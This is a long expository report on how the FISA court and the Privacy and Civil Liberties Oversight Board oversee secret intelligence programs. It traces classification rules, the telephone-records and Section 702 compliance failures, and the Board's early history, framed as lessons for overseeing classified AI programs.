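# Independent overseers of secret programs: the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the FISA court, and lessons for overseeing classified AI

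## What the two bodies are and how secrecy shapes their work

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the Board) are US government bodies that oversee intelligence agencies while working under secrecy rules themselves. Congress created the court in 1978, and its members are serving federal judges who rule in secret on government requests to conduct foreign intelligence surveillance. The Board, an independent agency since 2007, has five seats. It reviews counterterrorism programs and advises the President and Congress. Congressional committees and the agencies' own inspectors general oversee many of the same programs, but the court and the Board are the closest American precedents for an independent public overseer of classified AI programs.

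The court can refuse permission for surveillance, while the Board can only report and recommend. Both are weakened by secrecy rules that predate them. The agencies supply most of what either body knows, and neither body can declassify any of it.

### Who decides what is secret

Most classified information falls under a presidential order rather than a general statute. When the government's secrecy inspectors last reported, in August 2025, the order in force was *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009. Officials classify information at one of three levels: Confidential if they could reasonably expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave" damage.

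The power to make that first decision belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and the officials to whom they delegate it. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists 1,661 delegations at 19 agencies, 694 of them at the Top Secret level. Many more employees classify "derivatively", by copying markings from older documents or following an agency guide. The office examined nine of these guides and found defects in eight; three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. All nine came from the Departments of Commerce and State and from DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, so the result may not apply to the CIA or the National Security Agency (NSA).

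Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the people who enforce that ban also work in the executive branch. A cleared employee who thinks information is improperly classified can challenge the decision inside the agency and then before an interagency panel, which includes representatives of the Departments of State, Defense and Justice and the Director of National Intelligence. An agency head who loses there can appeal to the President, and the information stays classified in the meantime.

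Declassification follows the same lines of authority. The official who classified a document, or that official's successor or supervisor, can declassify it. The Director of National Intelligence can also do so for the intelligence agencies. An overseer with a report on a secret program must therefore ask the executive branch, usually the agency that runs the program, which sentences the public may read.

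The 9/11 Commission, whose 2004 report led Congress to create the Board, ran into this problem with its own records. It wanted them opened, including a 7,000-word summary of the President's intelligence briefings and seventeen interview transcripts. More than two decades after the attacks, the government had still not declassified them, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). That board, a separate advisory body, can only recommend to the President that they be released.

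### Clearances, need-to-know and closed programs

A security clearance is an agency's finding that a person is fit to see classified information up to a certain level. To see any particular information, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", which the White House order defines as "a determination within the executive branch" that the person requires specific information for a lawful government function. A separate White House order, *Access to Classified Information*, also requires both eligibility and need-to-know, and makes agency heads responsible for the arrangements.

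Some classified material is restricted further. Intelligence agencies divide information about sensitive sources and methods into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers, under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence. Special access programs, which are common in the military, work similarly and have stricter safeguards than is normal for information at the same classification level. Unless the President authorizes someone else, only the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and their principal deputies can create one. An agency head may restrict even the government's own secrecy inspectors, limiting access to the inspection office's director and one colleague or, for an extraordinarily sensitive program, to the director alone.

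An agency can also mark a document so that no recipient may pass it on without the agency's consent. Suppose a reviewer with a Top Secret clearance asks the FBI for a file that draws on NSA reporting. Someone at the FBI must agree that the reviewer needs the file and check whether a compartment covers any of it. If the NSA marked its part this way, the FBI must also get the NSA's permission. Each step serves security, since fewer readers means fewer leaks, but it also gives the agency under review a chance to delay or narrow the review without refusing it. Reviewers also cannot request files on a program they have never heard of.

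Congress can partly overcome this secrecy by ordering agencies to open their files to a named overseer, as it did for the Board. For the court, it instead required the government to apply for approval.

### The FISA court

Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Chief Justice picks eleven district judges for the FISA court from at least seven of the federal judicial circuits, and at least three of them must live near Washington. The Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Court of Review, 1978-present* records that the original number was seven. The President and Senate put these judges on the federal bench but have no part in choosing them for the FISA court. A judge serves on the FISA court for at most seven years and cannot return. The judge's ordinary seat lasts for life, and only Congress can end it early, by impeachment.

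The judges serve on the FISA court part-time, generally presiding for a week at a time on top of their regular caseloads, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, a guide on the intelligence agencies' public website. If eleven judges share the year evenly, each presides for about five weeks, which is not long to learn how a large collection system works.

The FISA court's judges sit in a secure part of the federal courthouse in Washington, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Almost all proceedings are ex parte, with only the government appearing. According to the official guide, this is because a target who knew of the surveillance would evade it and because the material is classified. Judges also approve criminal wiretaps ex parte, but those targets normally learn of the wiretap afterwards and can contest it. Most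 targets of intelligence surveillance never find out. In some cases the court hears from an amicus, a cleared outside lawyer or expert.

A three-judge court of review, also chosen by the Chief Justice, hears appeals from the FISA court, and the Supreme Court sits above both. The government can appeal when a judge denies its application, but when a judge approves one, usually no one is present to contest the decision. Congress later filled part of this gap by requiring the FISA court to refer to the court of review any question of law that needs a uniform answer or that a higher court should settle in the interest of justice. A company that receives an order to hand over data can also petition the FISA court.

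The FISA court approves two kinds of surveillance. In the traditional kind, the government names a target and shows probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group. Under Section 702, which Congress enacted in 2008 and let lapse in 2026, the government instead submits a yearly certification that sets out categories of intelligence and the rules for collecting it. The court reviews the certification and the rules but never sees the names of individual targets.

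Four terms describe what happens under such rules.

- Targeting is the choice of whose communications to collect. Under Section 702 an analyst may target a foreigner abroad, for instance through an email address, but may not target an American. If an American writes to that address, the agency collects the American's message too.
- Minimization is the set of limits on how long the agency may keep such a message, who may use it and who else may receive it.
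- A query is a search of data that the agency already holds. When an FBI agent types in the American's name, that is a U.S.-person query, and it can bring up the message although no judge ever approved surveillance of that American.
- Bulk collection has no targeting step at all. The agency takes in a whole class of records, as the NSA did with Americans' telephone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act until 2015, and picks out what it wants later by query.

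The court has considerable formal power. A judge can deny an application, attach conditions to it or enforce compliance with an earlier order, and officials who deliberately mislead the court face suspension or dismissal. But the court has no investigators, so it learns of violations mainly when agencies find their own errors and report them. The public learns of violations even later because the court's orders are classified when it issues them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* notes. The Director of National Intelligence decides how much of each significant opinion to release.

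### The Board

The President nominates the Board's five members, and the Senate confirms them, to six-year terms. Title 42 of the U.S. Code allows no more than three from one party and requires the President to consult the other party's leaders in Congress before choosing a member from outside the President's party. The chair works full time and the other four members work part time, according to the Board's *History and Mission*. Three members make a quorum.

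By statute, the Board may see all relevant records of any executive agency, including classified ones, and may interview any federal employee. It doesn't have to wait for an application, so it can choose a program and study it for a year or more. But its remit is limited to counterterrorism, which excludes secret programs with other purposes, and since 2015 the law has given it no right to information about covert action. Its staff also need clearances, which the agencies grant.

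The Board's power to enforce its requests for information is weaker than its right of access. If an official unreasonably refuses a request, the Board reports the refusal to the head of the official's agency, who must then provide the material. The statute specifies no penalty and no court remedy. To get records from a private company, a majority of members must ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena. The Attorney General may decline, but must then explain the decision in writing and notify the judiciary committees of Congress. Congress considered giving the Board its own subpoena power in 2007 but chose not to, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025).

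The statute does not let the Board halt or change a program. The Board must report to Congress and the President at least twice a year, list the proposals that agencies carried out against its advice, and publish as much as classification allows. Its reports can still be influential. When a federal appeals court considered Section 702 in *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), many of the procedures were still secret, and the judges relied largely on a Board report to describe the program.

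The statute does not address the removal of members. President Trump removed three members in January 2025, leaving only Beth Williams and no quorum, according to *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* from the trade news outlet Nextgov/FCW. She was still the only member in April 2026, according to the same outlet's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). That month the Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) was published as the work of its staff.

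| | FISA court | The Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The Chief Justice, from sitting federal judges | The President, with Senate consent |
| Who can remove | Congress, by impeachment | The statute sets no rule; the President removed three members in 2025 |
| What it sees | What the government files, plus anything a judge asks for | Any relevant agency record on counterterrorism, except covert action |
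| What it can order | Approval, denial, conditions, compliance | Nothing |
| Who hears of it | The government; the public after declassification | Congress and the President; the public as far as classification allows |

### Three kinds of deference

An overseer defers to an agency when it accepts the agency's word without checking it independently. It can defer about facts, danger or law, and each kind of deference has a different remedy, but critics often accuse the FISA court of deference only in general terms.

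Deference on facts is the most common kind. An FBI agent swears that a suspect met a foreign intelligence officer, and the judge accepts the statement without opening the case file. No overseer can check everything, but it can check samples if it has access to the files and has people who know where errors tend to occur.

Claims about danger are harder to test because they are predictions. Officials may warn that an attack will become more likely if a program ends, or that a source will die if a paragraph is published. The files alone will not settle such a claim, but an overseer can still ask for past cases in which the program mattered and ask whether another method would have worked as well. The classification system has deference to such predictions built into it. The official who classifies a document must be able to describe the damage that its release would do, but nobody outside the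 executive branch has to agree.

Overseers have the least reason to defer to the government on questions of law. They defer in this way when agency lawyers give a word such as "relevant" a very broad meaning and the overseer adopts it. Judges routinely interpret statutes and need no secret sources to do so. In an ex parte hearing, however, nobody argues for the narrower meaning, and while the opinion stays secret, no outside lawyer can point out a mistake. The same judge may challenge the government's legal theory in detail but accept its account of how its computers work.

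We can use the history of the two bodies to ask which of six features helped an overseer discover that an agency was wrong and change what it did. The features are access to records, technical expertise, an opposing voice, secure tenure, publicity, and the power to stop a program. The court has secure tenure and the power to stop a program, but for most of its history it had little of the other four. The Board has had access and publicity, but neither secure tenure nor the power to stop a program. Because there are only two bodies and each combines several features, we can't tell from one success which feature was responsible. Cases in which one overseer missed something that another later caught are more informative.

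## 1978 to 2011: the FISA court moves from single warrants to whole programs

Congress created the FISA court to decide whether the government could watch a particular person or foreign power. By 2011 its judges were also approving programs that collected millions of internet messages a year and the records of most Americans' telephone calls. The judges' ways of checking what the government told them had barely changed.

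### The bargain of 1978

In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church of Idaho investigated the intelligence agencies and found that they had spied on Americans for decades without seeking a judge's approval. The FBI had wiretapped Martin Luther King Jr., and the NSA had obtained millions of private telegrams from three American cable companies. Presidents of both parties had received political intelligence from this spying.

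The Supreme Court had already answered part of the legal question in 1972, in a case known as *Keith* after the trial judge. The Attorney General had approved wiretaps without a warrant, and they had picked up conversations of a man charged with bombing a CIA office in Michigan. The justices held that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even when it considers them a threat to national security. They declined to say what rule applied to foreign powers and their agents. But they suggested that security cases might justify looser standards than ordinary crime, and that a specially designated court could hear sensitive requests. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review noted these suggestions in *In re Sealed Case* (2002).

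Congress followed both suggestions in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Presidents had claimed the power to order foreign intelligence wiretaps on their own authority, but the act required a judge's approval for most such surveillance inside the United States. In return, the government could apply to a secret court, had to meet a lower standard than for criminal wiretaps, and generally did not have to tell the targets afterwards.

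Some lawyers thought federal judges should not take part in such an arrangement, because the Constitution limits them to real disputes between parties. Laurence Silberman made that argument to Congress in 1978. In 2002 he was one of the three judges who decided *In re Sealed Case*, and they wrote that later Supreme Court decisions had largely undermined it.

Before the Act took effect in May 1979, courts often deferred to the executive branch on foreign intelligence collection. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2002) noted this deference in an opinion that all seven of its judges joined. The judges said they too had given "great weight" to the government's reading of the Act, but insisted that they had the final say on its meaning.

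### One application, step by step

If FBI agents in Chicago had suspected in 2002 that an American engineer was passing documents to a foreign intelligence service, their warrant application would have gone through five stages.

1. The agents set out the facts in an affidavit. They check the draft for accuracy, and a supervising agent at FBI headquarters swears to it before the court.
2. A Justice Department office, which then had 31 lawyers, reviews the case and files the application.
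3. A senior official, normally the FBI Director, certifies that the agents are seeking foreign intelligence and that normal investigative methods cannot obtain it. The Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General must approve the application.
4. One judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and is using, or about to use, the telephones or other facilities in question. The judge also reviews the minimization rules.
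5. If the judge agrees, the order lasts up to 90 days. To continue, the government must apply again.

To count as an "agent of a foreign power," an American must knowingly take part in sabotage or terrorism, or in spying that involves or "may involve" a crime. Congress included "may involve" because an FBI agent may see a package change hands without knowing what is inside. A criminal wiretap order, by contrast, requires probable cause about a specific offense and lasts at most 30 days.

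The judge tests the certification less strictly than the claim that the engineer is a foreign agent. When the target is an American, the judge asks only whether the certification is clearly wrong, and may demand more information before deciding. The judge's power to refuse an application matters because the government can appeal but cannot take the application to a second judge.

The FISA court's judges described cases in which a single order let the FBI simultaneously monitor a target's telephones, email and computers and use microphones in the target's home, workplace and vehicles. The devices normally ran continuously. Agents sorted the results later and could keep anything unless it "could not be" foreign intelligence, a test the judges said heavily favored the government.

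If prosecutors used the recordings at a trial, they would have to tell the engineer. But the Attorney General could swear that disclosure would harm national security, and the trial judge would then review the application in private. The defense would have no chance to show that the affidavit was false. In an ordinary criminal case, the defense can challenge the affidavit, which gives agents a reason to be careful and sometimes exposes mistakes that the judge who approved the warrant could not have seen.

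### Seventy-five applications with errors

In 2000, the FISA court's judges learned how much they had been taking on trust. For years they had approved rules, known as the "wall", that kept criminal prosecutors from directing intelligence surveillance. The rules were meant to stop the FBI from using the easier legal standard for intelligence surveillance to build ordinary criminal cases. In some major terrorism investigations, agents needed the court's permission to pass intelligence to prosecutors.

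Beginning in March 2000, the government told the court that agents had passed on information without permission in four or five cases. In September it admitted errors in some 75 applications related to major terrorist attacks. According to the FISA court's opinion, one certification by the FBI Director wrongly stated that the target was not under criminal investigation. Some affidavits hid the fact that intelligence agents were sharing material with criminal investigators, and the FBI had not mentioned its earlier relationship with a target. In March 2001 the government reported another series of misstatements. It had described a wall between intelligence and criminal squads, when all the agents were on one squad and a single supervisor did the screening.

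At a special meeting in November 2000, the judges decided to accept no more inaccurate affidavits, even if the errors were unintentional. They also barred one FBI agent from swearing affidavits before them. The FBI then wrote new procedures for checking drafts. The court had no investigators of its own, so it waited for the Justice Department's internal ethics office to find out what had gone wrong. In May 2002, more than a year into that investigation, the judges wrote that nobody had yet explained the errors to them.

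By then the Attorney General had asked the court to drop the wall, citing the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The judges allowed wider information sharing but refused to let prosecutors recommend when to start, continue or expand surveillance. They also required the Justice Department to invite its intelligence lawyers to meetings between the FBI and prosecutors. Three senators made this significant ruling public on August 22, 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service.

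The government appealed, and the court of review heard its first case. Only the government was a party, but the judges accepted briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union and an association of criminal defense lawyers. In November 2002 the court of review reversed the decision. The judges reasoned that the FISA court had no basis for limiting the role of prosecutors, because the Patriot Act had changed the requirement that foreign intelligence be "the purpose" of the surveillance to "a significant purpose". They also thought the FISA court had probably exceeded its constitutional powers by trying to manage the internal organization of the Justice Department.

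The appeal judges had good grounds for rejecting the wall. The FISA court had cited no statutory text that required it, and witnesses had told Congress that confusion over the rules might have made the FBI miss chances to anticipate the 2001 attacks. But the judges dealt with the false affidavits in a footnote, where they suggested that confusion over the wall might explain some of them and noted that the Justice Department was still investigating. Their ruling removed one subject on which agents had made false statements, but it gave later judges no way to tell whether an affidavit was true.

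### From one suspect to everyone's records

In October 2001 President Bush authorized the NSA to intercept certain international communications without a warrant and to collect telephone and internet metadata in bulk. Metadata is information about a message or call, such as who contacted whom and when, but not its content. The President renewed the authorization about every thirty to sixty days until 2007. The FISA court did not authorize the program, although its presiding judge received a briefing on it, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

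Justice Department lawyers began to doubt parts of the legal basis in 2003. In March 2004 the President stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata, and the government asked the FISA court for permission to resume it. The request relied on the law for "pen registers", devices that originally recorded the numbers dialed from one telephone. An applicant had only to certify, without showing probable cause, that the information was likely to be relevant to a terrorism investigation or was foreign intelligence that did not concern an American.

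Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the plan in July 2004. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order*, she acknowledged that the collection was exceptionally broad and that nothing in the legislative history showed Congress had considered bulk collection of this kind. She held that the statute's wording still covered it. The government had argued that she could not examine the reasons behind its certification. She found this argument unpersuasive but did not rule on it, because the government had also supplied its reasons.

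The government gave its reasons in sworn statements and at a briefing whose audience included the Attorney General, the directors of the NSA and FBI, and the President's counsel. The NSA's director explained that analysts knew terrorists' emails were somewhere in the data but could not know in advance where. Judge Kollar-Kotelly concluded that the government's assessments were "fully considered and plausibly grounded in facts submitted to the Court". She also wrote that judges should defer to the executive branch on threats and on the value of intelligence. No one appeared before her to argue that a smaller collection would be enough.

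Judge Kollar-Kotelly did set limits. The NSA could collect only from channels relatively likely to carry terrorist messages. It could search the archive only by starting from an account, called a seed, for which it had "reasonable articulable suspicion" of a terrorist link. That standard requires specific facts but is lower than probable cause. From the seed, analysts could trace the accounts in contact with it and then the accounts in contact with those, a method called contact chaining. The NSA expected to send the FBI and CIA about 400 accounts a year, a quarter of them associated with Americans. She also warned that no one should treat her ruling as a precedent for collecting the content of messages in bulk.

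The government soon used it as a precedent for telephone records. Telephone companies had been handing over these records under the President's program, and they grew worried after the *New York Times* exposed another part of the program in December 2005. By early 2006, *USA Today* was investigating the telephone records. The government turned to Section 215 to get a court order that would compel the companies to help.

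Congress was then debating the renewal of Section 215, including proposals to narrow it. Nothing in the public debate revealed that government lawyers planned to use it to build a nationwide archive of call records. In March 2006 Congress renewed it and added a requirement that the government show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an authorized investigation.

The government's legal memorandum is dated May 23, 2006, and Judge Malcolm Howard signed the order the next day. Most of its ten pages were rules for handling the records, and no opinion explained why the law allowed the collection. The order required the companies to send new calling records to the NSA every day for about 90 days, and the court repeatedly renewed it.

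The Board later listed several legal problems that the memorandum did not discuss. Section 215 provided for the FBI to receive records, but the NSA received these. The government cited no text allowing it to demand records that did not yet exist. A separate privacy law barred telephone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include a Section 215 order. The government did not raise this last problem with the court until late 2008. A lawyer for the telephone companies or their customers could have raised all three at the start.

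### How far three hops reach

The 2006 order let analysts go three steps, or "hops", from a seed, compared with two under the internet order. The government reasoned that email chains fill up with spam, while a telephone is rarely used to contact many people at once.

The extra hop made a large difference. The Board gave an example in which each number has 75 contacts not already in the chain.

| Distance from the seed | New numbers reached | Running total |
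|---|---|---|
| One hop | 75 | 75 |
| Two hops | 75 × 75 = 5,625 | 5,700 |
| Three hops | 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 | 427,575 |

If each number has *n* new contacts, hop *k* adds *n* to the power *k* numbers. With 40 new contacts each, the third hop would add 64,000. Real chains grow more slowly because friends and colleagues call many of the same people. Busy numbers, such as those of a bank or an airline, make chains grow faster, although NSA technicians could remove "high volume" numbers before analysts saw the data.

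The NSA used nearly 300 seeds in 2012. If each seed's chain reached more than 420,000 telephone numbers and no chains overlapped, the results would cover over 120 million numbers. Late that year the court let the NSA run these searches automatically and keep the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspicion about the number they searched for. The suspicion requirement therefore protected only people whose numbers were not already in the store.

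### Can every record be relevant?

The government had to show that the calling records of people with no link to terrorism were relevant to terrorism investigations. It argued that terrorists use telephones, so the companies' records contain traces of their calls, and that investigators cannot pick those traces out in advance. Contact chaining could find them, it said, but the NSA could follow every link only if it already held everyone's records. The government concluded that everything in the archive was relevant because a search likely to produce leads required the full archive.

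This is less strange than it sounds, because courts in lawsuits and grand jury investigations often let one side demand a large set of files in which only a few will matter, since nobody can know which ones before reading them. Congress had also lowered the standard for business records. The 1998 law required the FBI to have specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign agent, and the 2001 and 2006 versions dropped that requirement. The court had also limited what the NSA could do with the archive, so no person ever looked at the vast majority of the records.

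Judge Kollar-Kotelly had accepted similar reasoning in 2004, when she held that relevance did not require a "tight fit" between the volume of data collected and the useful part. But she had more support for it, because internet providers generally did not keep the metadata that the NSA wanted, and a past contact would be lost unless the government had stored it. Telephone companies kept calling records for their own business, so the government could have asked them about one suspect at a time, though this would have been slower and limited to the records they still had. The 2004 order also covered only selected channels, while the telephone order covered essentially all the calling records of the companies that received it.

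The argument is weak because it has almost no limit. Terrorists also open bank accounts, rent cars, book hotels and borrow library books. If the government built a tool to search all such records for suspicious links, the same reasoning would make all of them relevant. In the cases the government cited, some fact about the investigation had narrowed the request, for example to the files of a doctor suspected of fraud. The Board rejected the government's reading in 2014 and could find no precedent for demanding every record of one type because a few might help.

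A defender could argue that the tool must be likely to produce leads, which excludes records that would be useless to search, but bank transfers and emails would probably still qualify. The rules on searching do not solve the problem either, because Congress applied the relevance test to the government's acquisition of records, which happens before any search. A federal judge in New York nevertheless accepted the government's reasoning in December 2013.

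The 2006 memorandum asked the court to defer to the executive branch's judgment about threats when interpreting "relevant", which extended that deference to a question of law. Because Judge Howard wrote no opinion, nobody can tell how far he accepted this argument. The court first explained its approval in August 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders. Even then, Judge Claire Eagan heard from Justice Department lawyers and FBI and NSA witnesses, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013).

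### Yearly rules in place of targets

In 2008 Congress made a similar change for the content of messages by enacting Section 702. The government no longer had to persuade a judge that a foreigner abroad was an agent of a foreign power, even when it collected that person's email from a company in the United States. Instead, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submitted a yearly certification.

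The judge had to decide whether the certification contained everything the statute required. The targeting rules had to be reasonably designed to aim at people outside the United States and to avoid intentionally collecting messages sent entirely between people inside it. The judge also had to review the minimization rules and decide whether the procedures as a whole satisfied the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. If the judge found a defect, the government had 30 days to correct it or stop the affected collection.

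Judges could hardly have reviewed each of the thousands of foreign targets under the old procedure, and most of those people had no Fourth Amendment rights. But to review a certification, a judge had to understand how a large computer system would behave, rather than weigh facts about one person as in the engineer's case. A false affidavit about one person damaged one case, but if the NSA misdescribed the system, the mistake affected everyone whose messages passed through it.

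### Judge Walton and the alert list

The telephone program had already had this problem. The court's orders allowed the NSA to search the records only with numbers that met the suspicion standard. But every day the NSA automatically compared incoming records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts, a practice left over from the President's program. On January 15, 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11 percent, had met the standard, according to the court's order of March 2, 2009.

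Justice Department lawyers discovered this after a briefing at the NSA that month and reported it to the court. The practice had gone on since the first order in May 2006. By then the court had renewed the program about ten times, relying partly on sworn statements in which officials described it inaccurately.

Judge Reggie Walton had signed the most recent renewal. In a January 28 order, he demanded to know who in the executive branch had known about the list and raised the possibility of contempt proceedings or a referral to investigators (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). The U.S. government (2009) admitted that its descriptions had been inaccurate and that the court's earlier orders had not authorized the practice, but it asked him to leave the program in place.

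The NSA said it had thought the restrictions applied only to "archived" data, not to records still on their way into the database. Judge Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", since it would have made the central safeguard optional. The NSA's director also offered a more believable explanation, that the people who reviewed the agency's reports to the court had used the same words to mean different things and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

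Other violations followed as the NSA searched its own systems:

- In April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the telephone records without realizing it. The NSA retrained them and changed the software, but two analysts later ran searches with 280 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard.
- A second automated tool had also been searching the records without approved numbers. Justice Department lawyers told the court's advisers on February 20, 2009, as the U.S. government's *Notification of Compliance Incident* (2009) records, and sent written notice six days later.
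- In June the government disclosed that the NSA had put search results, including information about Americans, into a database open to other intelligence agencies.

On March 2 Judge Walton wrote that he had lost confidence in the government's efforts to make its employees obey the court's orders. He found that the NSA's systems had never been adequately designed to comply. He let the collection continue because officials had repeatedly sworn that it was vital to national security. But he barred analysts from searching the records for any number the court had not first approved, and he ordered the NSA to complete a full review of its systems. After the June disclosure he demanded weekly reports on any sharing outside the agency.

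This arrangement lasted about six months. In September 2009 he returned the power to approve numbers to the NSA, under more detailed rules. The court could perhaps have kept that power without much extra work, since the agency used nearly 300 seeds in 2012, or fewer than six a week. Urgent cases would have needed a faster route.

The NSA also reviewed the 275 intelligence reports it had issued from the telephone records since 2006. It told the court that the alert list had prompted 31 of them but that none had resulted from a search with an unapproved number. If that is right, the practical harm was smaller than the number of violations suggests, but the court had only the NSA's own review to rely on.

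The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in 2009 after its review found eleven new areas of concern, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Walton, J.) (October 2009)*. The government let the program's authorization lapse, then in 2010 asked for a much larger volume of data from many more facilities, according to the Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Bates, J.) (July 2010)*. In an opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, Judge John Bates noted the government's "frequent failures to comply" with earlier orders, but the program resumed. The new collection went beyond the selected channels that had helped to justify the 2004 order. The NSA ended the program in 2011 after concluding that its value was limited, although its director had told the court in 2004 that this kind of collection would substantially improve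 the hunt for terrorists.

### Judge Bates and the bundled messages

On May 2, 2011, the government sent the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a letter "clarifying" how part of Section 702 collection worked. The NSA obtained most Section 702 messages from internet companies and collected the rest "upstream", from the cables and switches that carry internet traffic. According to the court, the government disclosed for the first time in this letter that upstream equipment captured whole "transactions".

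A transaction is a unit of data sent across the network, and it may hold one message or many. For instance, when a person opens an email inbox, the service may send a batch of messages. If one of them contained a target's address, the NSA collected the entire batch, including messages unrelated to the target. Some of these could be between two Americans inside the United States.

Judge Bates spent five months questioning the government about how often this happened. The NSA had acquired more than 13.25 million upstream transactions in the first half of 2011, about 9 percent of its Section 702 collection, according to emptywheel's *The 2011 Disclosures* (2013), a blogger's timeline that cites pages of his opinion. The agency could not sort the transactions automatically, so analysts examined a random sample of about 50,000 by hand. They could not determine the contents of 224 transactions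 in the sample that held several messages.

The NSA at first gave no estimate for domestic messages that traveled singly because it expected them to be rarer than domestic messages in bundles. But most transactions held a single message, and a lower rate in a much larger group can still produce a higher total. According to Georgetown Law's summary of the ruling, Judge Bates concluded that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of wholly domestic messages a year. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the government had purged 18,446 communications from six months of collection, out of 140.9 million. This small number is a weak measure of the problem because the NSA could purge only the messages it recognized as domestic. The sample was more informative because analysts looked at transactions that nobody had flagged.

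On October 3, 2011, Judge Bates ruled that the minimization rules violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment because they did too little to protect messages unrelated to any target. Lawfare, a national security law site, reported that he also doubted the accuracy of a series of government statements to the court. In a footnote, Bates wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection program. The first concerned the telephone records program.

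Judge Bates gave the government a choice between collecting less and protecting the collected messages better. The statute let it continue collecting for 30 days while it decided, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court explained in a later opinion. The government chose better protection, and new rules that took effect on October 31 restricted access to the transactions most likely to contain domestic messages. Analysts had to document certain decisions before using a message, which gave auditors a record to check later, and the NSA had to delete upstream data after two years instead of five. In a follow-up opinion for the court, Bates found that these changes fixed the defects.

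He got a quicker and more lasting change than Judge Walton had. Section 702 gave him a yearly decision and a deadline, and the government could satisfy him without giving up the program. He also had a measurement of the problem, though the NSA had produced it. But he didn't require the agency to stop collecting whole transactions, and he punished no one for the misstatements. The public learned of the ruling in August 2013, almost two years later.

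### How violations reached the judges

In each of these cases the court learned of the problem from the government itself. An employee or a government lawyer noticed that a practice did not match the court's orders or the government's earlier description. Justice Department lawyers then notified the court, sometimes first through its staff, and followed up in writing. The court's rules require the government to correct false statements and disclose violations. The judge could ask questions and demand sworn answers, but the same agencies supplied them.

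Self-reporting has strengths. NSA engineers know the systems far better than a visiting judge could, and outside inspectors might have taken years to find the alert list. Government lawyers disclosed facts that embarrassed the government and could have ended the programs. The Justice Department was especially useful because its lawyers had to explain the NSA's work to someone else, which gave them reason to ask what the agency's technical terms meant.

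But people can report a violation only if they recognize one. The NSA's own staff had misunderstood how the alert list related to the court's orders, so routine compliance checks did not expose the error. Judge Walton acknowledged that the court had to "rely heavily on the government to monitor this program", and he kept relying on the government after finding that it had failed. Closing a program after an honest report may discourage future reports, but nearly always letting it continue gives the agency little reason to prevent violations.

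After 2009 the government reported violations of the telephone orders to the court in great detail, including an email sent to the wrong address because of a typing error and a compliance report due on a Friday but filed the following Monday. But the court had also been approving upstream collection, and it did not learn until May 2011 that the NSA was capturing whole bundles of messages.

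## 2004 to 2016: the Board leaves the White House and reports on two secret programs

Judges Walton and Bates depended on the NSA to explain its own systems. Congress had created the Board in 2004 to review such programs from outside the agencies, but the Board had no members while the two judges were dealing with the alert list and the bundled messages. In January 2014, the Board finished its first full study of a program, the bulk collection of telephone records, which more than a dozen FISA court judges had approved. A majority of the Board's members concluded that the program was illegal and had done little to stop terrorism.

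### A board under the President's supervision

In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission observed that Americans had given their government enormous new powers since the attacks. It recommended a board within the executive branch to oversee the government's commitment to civil liberties.

In August 2004, before Congress acted, President Bush created a board of twenty-two officials, chaired by the Deputy Attorney General. They came from the Justice and Defense Departments, the intelligence agencies and other parts of the government, so many of them would have been reviewing their own departments. The group met six times and stopped when Congress created its own version later that year, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

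Congress required five members from outside the government and listed "independence" among their qualifications. But it placed the Board in the Executive Office of the President, under the President's "general supervision", and members served "at the pleasure of the President". The President appointed all five, and only the chairman and vice chairman needed Senate confirmation.

The arrangement broke down over the Board's first annual report to Congress. White House staff sent back edits that the members had not expected. The *Washington Post* counted more than 200 revisions, including the deletion of a passage on antiterrorism programs that intelligence officials had called "potentially problematic" for civil liberties. Lanny Davis, a Board member and former Clinton White House lawyer, resigned in May 2007. He told a House subcommittee that July that independent oversight was impossible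 while the White House treated members as its own staff. Judge Walton recounted the episode eighteen years later in a trial court opinion, which the government attached to its D.C. Circuit appeal, *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025).

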